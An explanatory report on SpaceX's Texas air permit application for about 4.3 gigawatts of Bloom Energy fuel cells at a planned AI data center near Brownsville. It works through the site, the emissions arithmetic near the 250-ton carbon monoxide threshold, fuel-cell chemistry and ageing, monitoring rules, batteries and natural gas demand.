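# SpaceX's Texas air permit application for 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells at its Starbase AI data center

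## What SpaceX has asked for, and where

On 13 November 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for an air permit to install about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells at a planned artificial intelligence (AI) data center near Brownsville, at the southern tip of Texas. The fuel cells, made by Bloom Energy of California, turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They need a permit because they still release some pollutants. At full output, they would generate more power than four ordinary nuclear reactors. SpaceX wants to use the data center to train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of satellites that carry AI computers.

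### The application

Bloomberg first reported the filing on 30 November, seventeen days after SpaceX submitted it, and TechCrunch followed on 1 December. SpaceX proposes to equip the plant with Bloom Energy Servers, which are packaged fuel-cell units made by Bloom Energy. It would install more than 13,000 of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TechCrunch and Bloomberg reports. Dividing 4.3 gigawatts by 13,000 gives about 330 kilowatts per unit.

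SpaceX told TCEQ that the fuel cells would have a capacity of "about 4.3 gigawatts", according to Hindustan Times' *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems* (2026). Some of the trade press rounds this down. Walton's *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (2026), for example, gives 4 gigawatts.

The application does not show that SpaceX has bought the fuel cells, and neither SpaceX nor Bloom Energy has confirmed a contract. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) notes that the filing also does not establish that the fuel cells would supply all of the site's electricity, a point most other coverage omits. SpaceX already holds a separate TCEQ approval for gas turbines on the same tract, and the emissions it reports for the fuel cells fall just under the 250 tons a year at which a stricter federal review would begin.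 Much of the argument over the project is about the combination of these two facts.

Anyone can search TCEQ's database of air permits, and the data firm Cleanview goes through it every day. But the public knows about the fuel-cell application mostly from news reports, including its capacity, number of units, emissions totals and stated purpose. Many of the later articles repeat Bloomberg or TechCrunch, so their agreement on 4.3 gigawatts is much weaker confirmation than separate readings of the filing would be.

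The turbines are better documented. *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026), from the local news site The 956 Report, reproduces pages from the registration that SpaceX's consultants filed on 8 September. The federal documents on the satellites are also public, as is the city of Starbase's notice of a hearing on a tax break for the data center.

### The site

Headlines place the project "at Starbase", the company town around SpaceX's launch site. *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026) puts it inside the industrial complex that serves as SpaceX's headquarters, about 20 miles east of Brownsville near Boca Chica Beach. These descriptions suggest that the data center would be next to the launch site.

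The land lies much closer to the city. In the turbine registration, SpaceX calls the place its "Boca Chica Facility" and gives coordinates of 25.957265 north and 97.369633 west, for a parcel on the north side of State Highway 4. The 956 Report puts that point roughly 13 miles west of the Starship launch pad. On the applicant's map, the tract stretches from Boca Chica Boulevard to the Port of Brownsville, which has petroleum tanks along its ship channel. These details come from the turbine filing, not the fuel-cell application, but 凤凰网科技 treats the two projects as sharing the site, and the dispute over how to count their emissions would make little sense if they didn't.

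The tract covers about 444 acres, or 0.7 square miles. SpaceX's application for a county tax break lists $24 billion of investment, about 500 permanent jobs and about 5,550 construction jobs, according to *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request* (Marigny, 2026). Marigny describes a large computing facility with a "natural gas power plant", which could mean turbines, fuel cells or both. If SpaceX spread 13,000 fuel-cell units evenly over the whole tract, there would be about 29 per acre, before setting aside any land for the data center. Reviewers of the site plan will want to know how SpaceX plans to stack or cluster the units.

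Brownsville removed the land from its city limits this year at SpaceX's request, according to Ardary's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed* (2026). As a result, a local moratorium on data centers does not apply to the project, according to KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026).

Starbase, a city largely incorporated by SpaceX employees, has since shown interest in the project by scheduling a hearing on a possible tax abatement, which Garcia (2026) reported on 10 November in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*. The city had also moved to annex about 7,133 acres of Cameron County, with hearings in September, according to The Texas Tribune. It is unclear whether those acres include the data center tract. If they do, annexation could put the "Starbase data center" within city limits,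 though the name would still misdescribe where the exhaust would come out.

### What the data center is for

SpaceX's application says the purpose is to train an AI model for Starmind, according to 金融界's *SpaceX拟为得州240亿美元数据中心部署约4.3吉瓦Bloom燃料电池* (2026) and EconoTimes. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers by processing huge quantities of data, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Operators can then run the finished model on other machines, which in this case would be in orbit.

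The Texas building would house custom chips that SpaceX is developing for its satellites, and models trained on the ground would later run on the same chips in space, according to Сизов (2026), in *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією*, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article. This split is plausible because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, which is far easier inside one building than between satellites.

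The fuel cells would not power the satellites, which run on sunlight. Some confusion is probably unavoidable, since TechCrunch and others use "Starmind" for both the Texas building and the satellite network.

According to a public notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses satellites and their radio links, SpaceX asked on 30 January 2026 for authority to launch the network. The request covered up to one million satellites. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to its critics, argues that demand for AI computing is surging and that orbit offers "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling". Radiative cooling sheds heat into space as infrared light, without the water that many data centers on the ground consume.

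Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to SpaceX's plan for one million orbital data center satellites, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, twelve days after SpaceX applied for the fuel cell permit.

The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters in size and would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit.

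Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), citing the FCC, gives SpaceX deadlines of November 2033 to start, 2035 for a tenth of the million satellites and November 2038 for half, and found no stated requirement to launch them all. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) instead reports that the license requires the full million by 2040. On either account, the FCC's first deadline is seven years away. SpaceX may well move faster than the deadlines require, but a data center built on the ground in the next year or two could operate for many years before the satellite network is close to complete.

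How the power will be used matters to the air permit because SpaceX maintains that the turbine and fuel-cell projects are economically independent of each other. TechCrunch describes a second data center on the tract, with conventional chips, that would draw on some of the gas turbines.

### How a rocket company came to build data centers

SpaceX entered this business in February 2026 by buying xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the Grok chatbot. The two companies tied the merger to plans for data centers in space, according to The 956 Report.

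Through xAI, SpaceX gained Colossus, a group of very large computing sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had brought in dozens of temporary gas turbines to power its expansion, and *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes the resulting fights over permits and pollution. The first equipment for Brownsville follows the same pattern.

SpaceX's data center plans have grown since the merger. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) count 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several sites at the start of November. They report that the company has raised its 2027 target from 10 gigawatts to about 13, and they compare that with everything Google has built since 1999. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this industry, and think the target is achievable, though they acknowledge that many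 people have told them it is impossible. A request for 4.3 gigawatts at a single site looks less unusual from a company with a 13-gigawatt target than it would from almost any other.

### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and nameplate capacity

A gigawatt, or a billion watts, measures the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. A gigawatt-hour is the amount of electricity a one-gigawatt plant delivers in an hour. Running constantly at full output, 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells would produce about 103 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 37,700 a year.

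The 4.3 gigawatts are nameplate capacity, the most the equipment can produce by its maker's rating. Average output is lower because units stop for maintenance and the computers' demand rises and falls. A plant without a grid connection also needs spare units to cover failures, so its owner will install more capacity than the data center ever draws. If the fuel cells averaged 80 percent of their rating, an illustrative figure that isn't from the filing, they would deliver 3.4 gigawatts on average and about 30,000 gigawatt-hours a year. Nameplate capacity determines how much equipment SpaceX must buy, but the plant's annual fuel use depends on the energy it actually produces.

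Data centers are also measured in gigawatts, but the figure usually refers to the power the site consumes. It is only roughly comparable to a power plant's generating capacity, because a 4.3-gigawatt plant probably serves a somewhat smaller data center.

With that caution in mind, 金融界's comparison of the fuel cells to more than four conventional nuclear reactors is fair for reactors of about one gigawatt each. The largest AI data centers running in late 2026 are probably also about one gigawatt each. Their owners seldom disclose how much power a site draws, so an exact ranking isn't possible, but projects still under construction give firmer comparisons. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, uses Cleanview's permit tracking to describe two of them, one for OpenAI in Shackelford County and one for Anthropic south of Dallas. Deceleration's *‘Largest Power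 Project’ in U.S. Brings Record-Setting Pollution Permit to West Texas* covers the largest, GW Ranch, a complex of gas plants and data centers in Pecos County that has its permit.

| Project or group | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines for SpaceX's Boca Chica site, first phase | about 0.75 | The 956 Report |
| On-site gas plant for Anthropic's campus | 1.6 | Thomas |
| On-site gas plant for OpenAI's campus, permit pending | 2.6 | Thomas |
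| All on-site gas plants for Texas data centers, operating or under construction | about 3 | Thomas |
| All SpaceX data centers under construction, early November 2026 | 3.6 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| SpaceX's proposed fuel cells | about 4.3 | Hindustan Times |
| GW Ranch, permitted | 7.65 | Deceleration |
| All gas plants now operating in Texas | about 84 | Thomas |

SpaceX proposes to put more generating capacity on one tract than developers have built or started building at all Texas data centers with their own gas supply combined. TCEQ has already permitted a larger project, GW Ranch.

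### Why build a power plant at all

Most large users of electricity buy it from the grid, but a customer who wants a gigawatt or more has to wait, and the wait can last years. The utility must first study how the new load would affect the network, then build lines and substations, and often somebody must also build new power plants. Meanwhile, a data center's chips lose value, and competitors who already have power can keep training AI models.

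Developers have responded by generating electricity on their own land. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it never passes through the utility's meter. According to EconoTimes, Musk has said that electricity, more than chip supply, is the main constraint on expanding AI computing, and that SpaceX's integrated power generation could speed up its projects. Bill Thayer, a senior vice president at Bloom, makes the same case for the company's product, arguing that the sooner a site has power, the sooner it produces tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument, but the behavior of other developers supports it.

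Texas has permitted 24 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for data centers, by Thomas's count, but only about 3 gigawatts are operating or under construction. The rest is waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. A Texas permit is therefore weak evidence that a plant will be built, and an application is even weaker evidence.

A developer that generates power on site must secure the fuel, provide its own backup, and obtain an air permit that a grid customer would not need for its everyday supply. The equipment can also be as hard to get as a grid connection. Manufacturers of conventional gas turbines have orders stretching into the early 2030s, according to Сизов, partly because they cannot easily expand production. For a company that wants several gigawatts sooner than that, fuel cells are one of the few alternatives that run on the same gas.

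## How the fuel cells work and what they would emit

SpaceX wants to install solid oxide fuel cells, named for a thin ceramic layer inside each cell. They take in natural gas and air and produce electricity, heat, steam, carbon dioxide and small amounts of other gases. The most detailed public description of Bloom's current model comes from New Mexico, where Yucca Growth Infrastructure has proposed a 2.46-gigawatt plant of the same units for another data center. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026) describes the state's review of that plant.

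### From pipeline gas to electricity

Sulfur must be removed from the gas before it reaches the fuel cells. Pipeline gas contains traces of it, partly because gas companies add smelly sulfur compounds so that people notice leaks. Sulfur sticks to the nickel that catalyzes the reactions on the fuel side of a cell, and the cell loses power. Vessels packed with an adsorbent material catch the sulfur first. According to Yucca Growth Infrastructure's *Startup, Shutdown, and Maintenance Emissions (SSM)* (2026), part of its permit application, the New Mexico plant would have about 95 pairs of these vessels, and crews would replace the packing about every two years. In *Issues with Air Permit*, a public comment on the New Mexico plant, Alexander Wallack objects that the used packing is hazardous waste and that Bloom has faced fines of $210,000 and $1,161,000 for mishandling such waste.

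The clean gas then mixes with steam at the anode, the fuel side of the cell. At 700 to 900 degrees Celsius, methane and steam react to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide (CO), a step called reforming. Bloom reforms methane inside the cell, using heat from the cell's other reactions, while many industrial plants use a separate furnace.

Air flows past the opposite side, the cathode. Oxygen molecules there pick up electrons and become negatively charged ions. The ceramic layer between the two sides lets these ions through when hot but blocks gases and electrons. The ions cross to the anode, combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and give up their extra electrons. Those electrons can get back to the cathode only through an outside circuit, and their flow is the electric current.

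| Step | Side of the cell | Reaction for one molecule of methane |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming | Fuel | CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂ |
| Oxygen becomes ions | Air | 2O₂ + 8 electrons → 4O²⁻ |
| Hydrogen reacts | Fuel | 3H₂ + 3O²⁻ → 3H₂O + 6 electrons |
| Carbon monoxide reacts | Fuel | CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2 electrons |
| Total | | CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O |

Some of the carbon monoxide reacts with steam instead, which makes carbon dioxide and more hydrogen but leaves the total unchanged. Burning methane gives the same total but releases all of the energy as heat, while a fuel cell can turn more than half of it directly into electricity.

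One cell produces less than a volt, so Bloom stacks cells together and combines the stacks into power modules with hundreds of cells each. Several modules share a cabinet with a fuel processor and electronics that convert the direct current into the alternating current buildings normally use. Each complete unit, called an Energy Server, delivers 325 kilowatts, so 4.3 gigawatts would need about 13,230 of them.

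Computer chips run on direct current, so a data center normally has to convert the power back. In slides, Bloom Energy proposes feeding 800-volt direct current straight to the computers, which it says is 7 to 10 percent more efficient than a conventional supply. That is a sales claim, and the reported details of the application don't show which arrangement SpaceX has chosen.

### Why NOx is low, and where the other pollutants come from

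Air is mostly nitrogen, which reacts with oxygen at high temperatures to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). The reaction is very slow below about 1,300 degrees Celsius and speeds up steeply above that. Flames in a gas turbine easily exceed that temperature, and turbine makers work hard to keep them as cool as possible. A fuel cell runs hundreds of degrees below that threshold. Most of the nitrogen also stays on the air side of the ceramic and leaves unchanged.

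Carbon monoxide, by contrast, is produced by design, because the cell uses it as fuel. A cell can't use all its fuel, because if the hydrogen and carbon monoxide ran out before the gas reached the exit, the incoming oxygen would oxidize the nickel in the anode and damage it. Solid oxide systems therefore leave some fuel unused, then recycle it or oxidize it with a catalyst or burner on the way out. Any that remains is emitted in the exhaust.

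Bloom's published rates for carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, if accurate, imply that only about one carbon atom in 37,000 leaves as carbon monoxide. Because that fraction is so small, a slight change in how completely the system cleans up its leftover fuel could noticeably change the annual carbon monoxide total.

The volatile organic compounds (VOCs) are mainly carbon-based gases heavier than methane, which the regulations count separately. Natural gas already contains some, about 2 percent by weight in Yucca's calculations, and a little passes through the cells or forms along the way. More escapes when crews open the sulfur vessels. The New Mexico plant's listed emissions also include about a ton of methanol and a fifth of a ton of benzene a year.

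### Efficiency, ageing and water

The current data sheet from Bloom Energy (2026) lists an electrical efficiency of 65 to 53 percent, presumably 65 percent for a new module and 53 percent at the end of its life. A brochure from Bloom Energy (2025) lists a lifetime average of 54 percent, which is close to the bottom of that range and safer to use for planning.

These percentages use the fuel's lower heating value, which leaves out the energy carried off by water vapor. Gas suppliers usually bill by the higher heating value, which includes it. On that basis, the same fuel cells are about 59 to 48 percent efficient. Comparisons of fuel cells with other equipment are often wrong because they mix the two measures.

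Fuel cells wear out gradually as their seals and contacts degrade and heat changes the structure of their electrodes. A worn cell needs more gas to make the same electricity. Yucca says in its application that it expects to swap power modules about once every five years while the rest of the unit keeps running.

In *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*, Dhruv Patel argues that the decline comes sooner than that. Patel wrote the article for Hunterbrook Media using up to 15 years of public meter data. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against Bloom's shares when the article came out in 2026. In California, the median efficiency of more than 200 Bloom projects started at 55.6 percent and fell to 47.9 percent in the fifth year. In New York, 37 systems started at 52 percent and lost an average of 2.4 percentage points a year. These figures appear to use the fuel's higher heating value,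 because Patel treats 46.9 percent as Bloom's usual guarantee, which equals 52 percent using the lower heating value.

Power output also fell. The median California project delivered about 84 percent of its rated power over the years on record, and a roughly 30-megawatt fleet in Delaware averaged about 86 percent. Both figures are below the 95 percent that Bloom has typically guaranteed.

Hunterbrook's fund stood to profit from bad news, but the readings come from government programs and utilities, and anyone can check them. A stronger objection is that most of the New York units are older-generation hardware. Bloom has also argued that the right measure is cumulative efficiency since installation, and by that measure 82 of the 126 American plants Patel examined stayed above the guarantee. Newer equipment seems to start at a higher efficiency. A small Korean plant that opened in 2022 began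 at about 58 percent, although it had dropped to 52 percent by 2024. SpaceX's fuel cells will probably be more efficient than the old New York fleet but decline in a similar way.

Fuel cells have the advantage of making more steam than they use while running. Each methane molecule yields three molecules of water at the anode, and reforming the next methane molecule takes only one. Yucca's application lists water use only at start-up. A data center may still need a lot of water to cool its computers.

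### Checking the reported tonnages

According to SpaceX's application, the fuel cells would emit 57 tons of NOx, 188 tons of VOCs and 245 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Сизов and 凤凰网科技 both report these numbers secondhand from TechCrunch.

They are easy to test. Running at full output all year (8,760 hours), 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells would generate 37.67 million megawatt-hours. The 245 tons of carbon monoxide equal 490,000 pounds (a US ton is 2,000 pounds), or 0.0130 pounds per megawatt-hour. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two pollutants and compares the results with Bloom's 2026 data sheet. Its last column adds a 15 percent safety margin.

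| Pollutant | Reported tons a year | Implied pounds per MWh | Bloom's data sheet, pounds per MWh | Data-sheet rate at full output, tons | With 15% added, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 57 | 0.0030 | 0.003 | 56.5 | 65 |
| VOCs | 188 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 188.3 | 217 |
| CO | 245 | 0.0130 | 0.013 | 244.8 | 282 |

All three figures reported by TechCrunch match, to the nearest ton, Bloom's published rates multiplied by the plant's maximum output. SpaceX therefore almost certainly calculated them this way, and TechCrunch almost certainly copied them correctly. Because the match is so close, we also know that SpaceX added no safety margin.

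Yucca did add a 15 percent margin to the data-sheet rates at full output. The New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), a draft from July, includes that margin and would allow the plant 37.2 tons of NOx, 124.0 of VOCs and 161.2 of carbon monoxide. Such a margin is more often ordinary caution about equipment that nobody has run at this scale, though Wallack takes it as a sign that the consultants lacked confidence in the numbers. The same margin would have raised SpaceX's carbon monoxide total to about 282 tons, above the federal threshold of 250 tons.

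The press reports don't mention particulates, the fine dust that harms lungs. Bloom says its equipment emits none and that tests have picked up dust already in the intake air. Yucca's consultants nonetheless used test results to estimate emissions of 0.00608 pounds per megawatt-hour, before adding the margin. At that rate, SpaceX's plant would emit about 115 tons a year, twice its NOx emissions. If Bloom is right, much of that dust would have been in the air anyway, but SpaceX's filing should explain how it accounts for this.

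### How good are Bloom's rates?

The emission rates on Bloom's data sheets have changed. Bloom Energy (2017) told Connecticut regulators only that its units emitted less than 0.01 pounds of NOx and less than 0.05 pounds of carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour. A data sheet from Bloom Energy (2023) gave specific rates of 0.0017 for NOx and 0.012 for carbon monoxide. The rates SpaceX used, 0.003 for NOx and 0.013 for carbon monoxide, had appeared on the data sheets by 2025.

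Another data sheet, from Bloom Energy (2025), lists the test methods behind the rates. Bloom measured NOx and carbon monoxide with a California state method. It measured VOCs with a method from the Los Angeles area's air district that expresses the mixture as if it were all hexane, a single compound. Both methods are recognized, but the data sheet doesn't give the number of units tested, their age or the spread of the results.

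The California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order DG-058* (2024) certifies Bloom's 325-kilowatt unit, and Bloom cites the certificate on its current data sheet. The certificate establishes only that emissions stay below 0.07 pounds of NOx, 0.10 pounds of carbon monoxide and 0.02 pounds of VOCs per megawatt-hour. A unit could emit seven times as much carbon monoxide as the data sheet states and still meet the limit.

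| Source of the carbon monoxide rate | Pounds per MWh | Tons a year from 4.3 GW at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy, 2023 data sheet | 0.012 | 226 |
| Bloom Energy, 2026 data sheet | 0.013 | 245 |
| Rate that would reach 250 tons | 0.0133 | 250 |
| New Mexico Environment Department, draft limit | 0.015 | 282 |
| Bloom Energy, 2017 ceiling | below 0.05 | below 942 |
| California Air Resources Board, ceiling | 0.10 | 1,883 |

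Wallack writes that the New Mexico figures are based on three four-hour tests of a 65-kilowatt unit in 2026. The unit was probably a single power module, since 65 kilowatts is exactly a fifth of an Energy Server's capacity. The NOx and carbon monoxide rates can't have come from these tests, because Bloom had published those rates in 2025, but the particulate rate may have. Wallack's broader complaint is still reasonable. According to Patel, the largest sites Bloom has disclosed are two 40-megawatt plants in South Korea, and SpaceX's would be more than a hundred times the size of either.

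### Compared with gas turbines

Even if the fuel cells emitted several times more NOx than Bloom's rate, they would be much cleaner than the turbines SpaceX plans for the same tract. 凤凰网科技 cites a press calculation that the 35 first-phase turbines, which total about 748 megawatts, would emit 458 tons of NOx if they ran constantly for a year. That is 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, more than 45 times the fuel cells' rate. At that rate, the turbines could not run at full power all year without exceeding their permit limit, which The 956 Report puts at just under 250 tons. Similar turbines supplying the whole 4.3 gigawatts would emit about 2,600 tons a year.

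Those are temporary machines, and a large new power station would emit less. Permits for big combined-cycle plants, which use a turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity, often limit NOx and carbon monoxide to about 2 parts per million each. For an efficient plant with catalysts in the exhaust, that is roughly 0.05 pounds of NOx and 0.03 pounds of carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour. By this rough conversion, Bloom's cells would emit about a fifteenth as much NOx but nearly half as much carbon monoxide, the pollutant that brings SpaceX close to the federal threshold.

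### A two percent margin

The fuel cells would emit 250 tons of carbon monoxide if their true emission rate were 0.0133 pounds per megawatt-hour, about 2 percent higher than Bloom's stated 0.0130. At the stated rate, a plant of up to about 4.39 gigawatts would stay under 250 tons. SpaceX may have sized the project to stay under that amount, though nothing public confirms that.

Rounding alone could eliminate SpaceX's margin. Bloom gives the rate as 0.013, which could be rounded from anything between 0.0125 and 0.0135. The top of that range would mean 254 tons a year. The listed rate rose 8 percent, from 0.012 in the 2023 data sheet to 0.013 in the later ones, an increase four times SpaceX's margin. A reviewer could resolve the rounding uncertainty by asking Bloom for the test results to another decimal place.

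Emissions from start-ups are harder to assess. Raw natural gas contains almost no carbon monoxide, so purging the sulfur vessels releases mostly methane and a small amount of VOCs. Yucca calculates that purging would emit about a third of a ton of VOCs in its busiest year, which scales to about 0.6 tons for SpaceX's plant. New Mexico's reviewers couldn't confirm Yucca's estimate because nothing inherently limits how often crews purge the vessels, and they wrote a limit into the draft permit.

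Warming up cold cells may matter more for carbon monoxide, because a system below its working temperature cleans up leftover fuel less thoroughly. SpaceX has about 5 tons to spare, or roughly 0.8 pounds per unit per year, while a unit in normal operation emits about 37 pounds a year. A few high-emission restarts per unit could therefore matter, and Bloom's data sheet gives no separate rate for them.

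Ageing could also raise the carbon monoxide rate. Bloom gives a range for carbon dioxide, which rises as efficiency falls, but a single fixed number for carbon monoxide. If carbon monoxide rises in proportion to the gas a unit consumes, a drop in efficiency from 54 to 53 percent would use up nearly the whole margin. In the data Patel compiled, a typical New York system lost that much efficiency in about five months.

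However, worn cells also produce less electricity. If SpaceX's fleet aged like the median California project, its efficiency would fall from 55.6 to 47.9 percent and its output to 84 percent of its rating. The plant would burn 16 percent more gas per megawatt-hour but deliver 16 percent fewer megawatt-hours. If carbon monoxide rose from Bloom's stated rate in proportion to gas use, the plant would emit about 239 tons a year, slightly less than SpaceX estimates for a plant in perfect condition. But carbon monoxide might rise faster or slower than gas use.

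Actual emissions may stay below 250 tons, mainly because a plant with spare units rarely runs all of them at full power. At an average of 90 percent of full output, SpaceX's fuel cells would emit 220 tons of carbon monoxide, and their emission rate could be 13 percent higher than Bloom states before the total reached 250 tons. At 80 percent, they would emit 196 tons. However, regulators generally count what a plant could emit at full capacity unless its permit limits it to less. If SpaceX accepted a cap on annual generation at 95 percent of the maximum, the estimate would fall to about 233 tons and the application would be much easier to defend.

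SpaceX could also clean the exhaust. Wallack asks why the New Mexico plant has no pollution controls, and argues that catalysts could remove more than 90 percent of the carbon monoxide and NOx. That figure may be optimistic for such dilute gases, and fitting catalysts to thousands of stacks would add cost. But removing even a tenth of the carbon monoxide would give SpaceX nearly six times its current margin.

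### Measuring emissions from 13,000 units

A large gas-fired power station usually has a few tall stacks, and instruments in each can record NOx continuously. A comparable fuel cell plant releases its exhaust through thousands of small outlets. The New Mexico plant would group its fuel cells into 2,275 clusters of about one megawatt, each with its own stack. SpaceX's plant would have about 4,000 stacks if it were built the same way.

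New Mexico's draft permit deals with this by sampling. The operator would test the exhaust of 1 percent of the clusters in each new batch, with a minimum of six for smaller batches. Each year it would test another 1 percent, starting with the least efficient untested clusters. To calculate the plant's emissions, it would multiply the highest result from the latest tests by the total electricity generated, as recorded by a meter on every Energy Server.

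These rules are sensible, but SpaceX's small margin would make them hard to meet. If one tested cluster emitted more than 0.0133 pounds of carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour, the formula would apply that rate to all 4,000 clusters and put the plant above 250 tons at full output. A limit based on the average of the tests would be fairer to SpaceX, but it would need a larger sample to be reliable. Ordinary exhaust tests are also not accurate to within 2 percent at such low concentrations, so a pass or fail could result from measurement error.

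Other parts of the draft are looser. At 1 percent a year, testing every cluster once would take a century. If the early results are all below three-quarters of Bloom's stated rates, or too low to detect, the operator may test only two clusters a year from each year's batch. It would have to return to 1 percent only after a result above ten times the stated rates. That threshold would be far too high for SpaceX, whose plant would emit about 2,450 tons of carbon monoxide a year if every unit emitted at that rate.

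TCEQ has not published the conditions it would set for SpaceX. The useful ones to look for are a stated emission rate, a minimum number of tests, and a rule for calculating annual emissions from the test results.

Annual tonnage is also a poor guide to what people nearby would breathe, which depends on where the exhaust goes. For a smaller fuel-cell project in Ohio, the City of Hilliard's *Air Modeling Review of Proposed Data Center Fuel Cells* (2026) found that the exhausts seemed to sit no higher than the tops of the units. Wind passing over closely spaced rows can pull the gases down and recirculate them near the ground. New Mexico's draft requires stacks at least 30 feet tall, and the state's modeling predicted no breach of air quality standards there. SpaceX's project would have almost twice the capacity of the New Mexico project, in different terrain and weather, so it would need its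 own modeling to support the same conclusion.

### Swings in demand, and the batteries

AI training is difficult for any power plant to supply because its power use changes abruptly. Thousands of chips process a batch of data at the same time, then pause to exchange results before starting the next. Power use drops during the pause and jumps back afterwards, sometimes within a fraction of a second. It can also fall suddenly when a fault stops the job or the system pauses to save its progress. On a large grid, other customers and generators absorb much of this variation, but a stand-alone plant has to handle all of it.

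Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom's modular cells can ramp up or down. They can do this over minutes, and an operator can also switch whole units in and out, but sub-second changes are harder. When the computers draw more current, oxygen ions cross the ceramic faster and consume fuel faster, but valves and blowers need time to deliver more gas. If the current rises too far ahead of the gas supply, the anode runs short of fuel and can be permanently damaged. Repeated changes also heat and cool the ceramic unevenly, and New Mexico's reviewers say the risk of cracking calls for strict temperature control. A fuel cell lacks a turbine's heavy spinning rotor, which can briefly supply extra energy, so it needs capacitors or batteries to meet sudden increases in demand.

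Swings in demand could also affect emissions. A sudden drop leaves the cells with more fuel than they can use, and if the system lets some of the extra carbon monoxide escape, the emission rate in service would be higher than in a steady test. Bloom's published rates don't show how large this effect is.

The site's reported $250 million of Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, could help with most of these problems. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, that sum would buy about one gigawatt-hour of storage. Batteries of this type usually take two to four hours to discharge fully, so they would deliver 250 to 500 megawatts, or 6 to 12 percent of the fuel cells' rated output.

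The batteries' power output, rather than the energy they store, limits how large a swing in demand they can smooth. Covering a 500-megawatt swing for ten seconds takes only about 1.4 megawatt-hours, a tiny part of what they hold, but a swing of a gigawatt or more would exceed their power output. SpaceX would then have to add batteries or smooth the load in software. Some operators have their chips run unneeded calculations during pauses to keep power use level, which wastes electricity and gas.

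The same batteries could not power the data center through an interruption in the gas supply. Their one gigawatt-hour is about 14 minutes of supply at 4.3 gigawatts, and they couldn't deliver it that quickly. They could cover the loss of several hundred fuel-cell units while others increased their output, or give the computers time to save their work.

Batteries would also let SpaceX run the fuel cells closer to their rated output, because fewer units would have to be kept in reserve for jumps in demand. SpaceX could then do more computing with the same 4.3 gigawatts. But the plant's average output would also move closer to its maximum, and the gap between the two is SpaceX's best protection against exceeding 250 tons of carbon monoxide.

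## How much natural gas the plant would use, and its carbon dioxide

At full output, SpaceX's fuel cells would use about 700 million cubic feet of natural gas a day and release about 15 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Both figures are calculated from Bloom's data sheet. 凤凰网科技's report on the application gives emissions only for NOx, VOCs and carbon monoxide, which total 490 tons.

### Daily gas demand

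A plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses to make a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Bloom Energy lists heat rates of 5,811 to 7,127 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, presumably from new cells to worn ones. These figures use the higher heating value. Bloom's lifetime average efficiency of 54 percent is equivalent to about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

The plant would generate 103.2 million kilowatt-hours a day at full output. At 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it would need about 722 billion Btu of gas a day. Pipeline gas contains roughly 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, so this is about 697 million cubic feet a day. The table also shows demand at an assumed average load of 80 percent.

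| Condition of the fuel cells | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Full output, million cubic feet a day | 80 percent load, million cubic feet a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5,811 | 578 | 463 |
| Lifetime average | about 7,000 | 697 | 557 |
| Worn, at the end of Bloom's range | 7,127 | 709 | 567 |

SpaceX's yearly gas bill would depend on the plant's average load, but its pipeline would have to carry enough gas for the peak load. At an illustrative price of $3 per million Btu, the gas for a year at full output would cost about $790 million.

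The plant's peak gas use would be close to the intake of a small export terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Texas LNG, such a terminal planned at Brownsville, has arranged for a pipeline to deliver about 720 million cubic feet a day, according to EnergyJobShop. The federal Energy Information Administration's *New pipelines will bring significant volumes of natural gas* (2023) lists more than 20 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity for five other terminals, an average of about 4 billion each.

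The gas turbines planned for the same tract would add to the demand. The 748 megawatts in the first phase would use about 170 million cubic feet of gas a day, assuming 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

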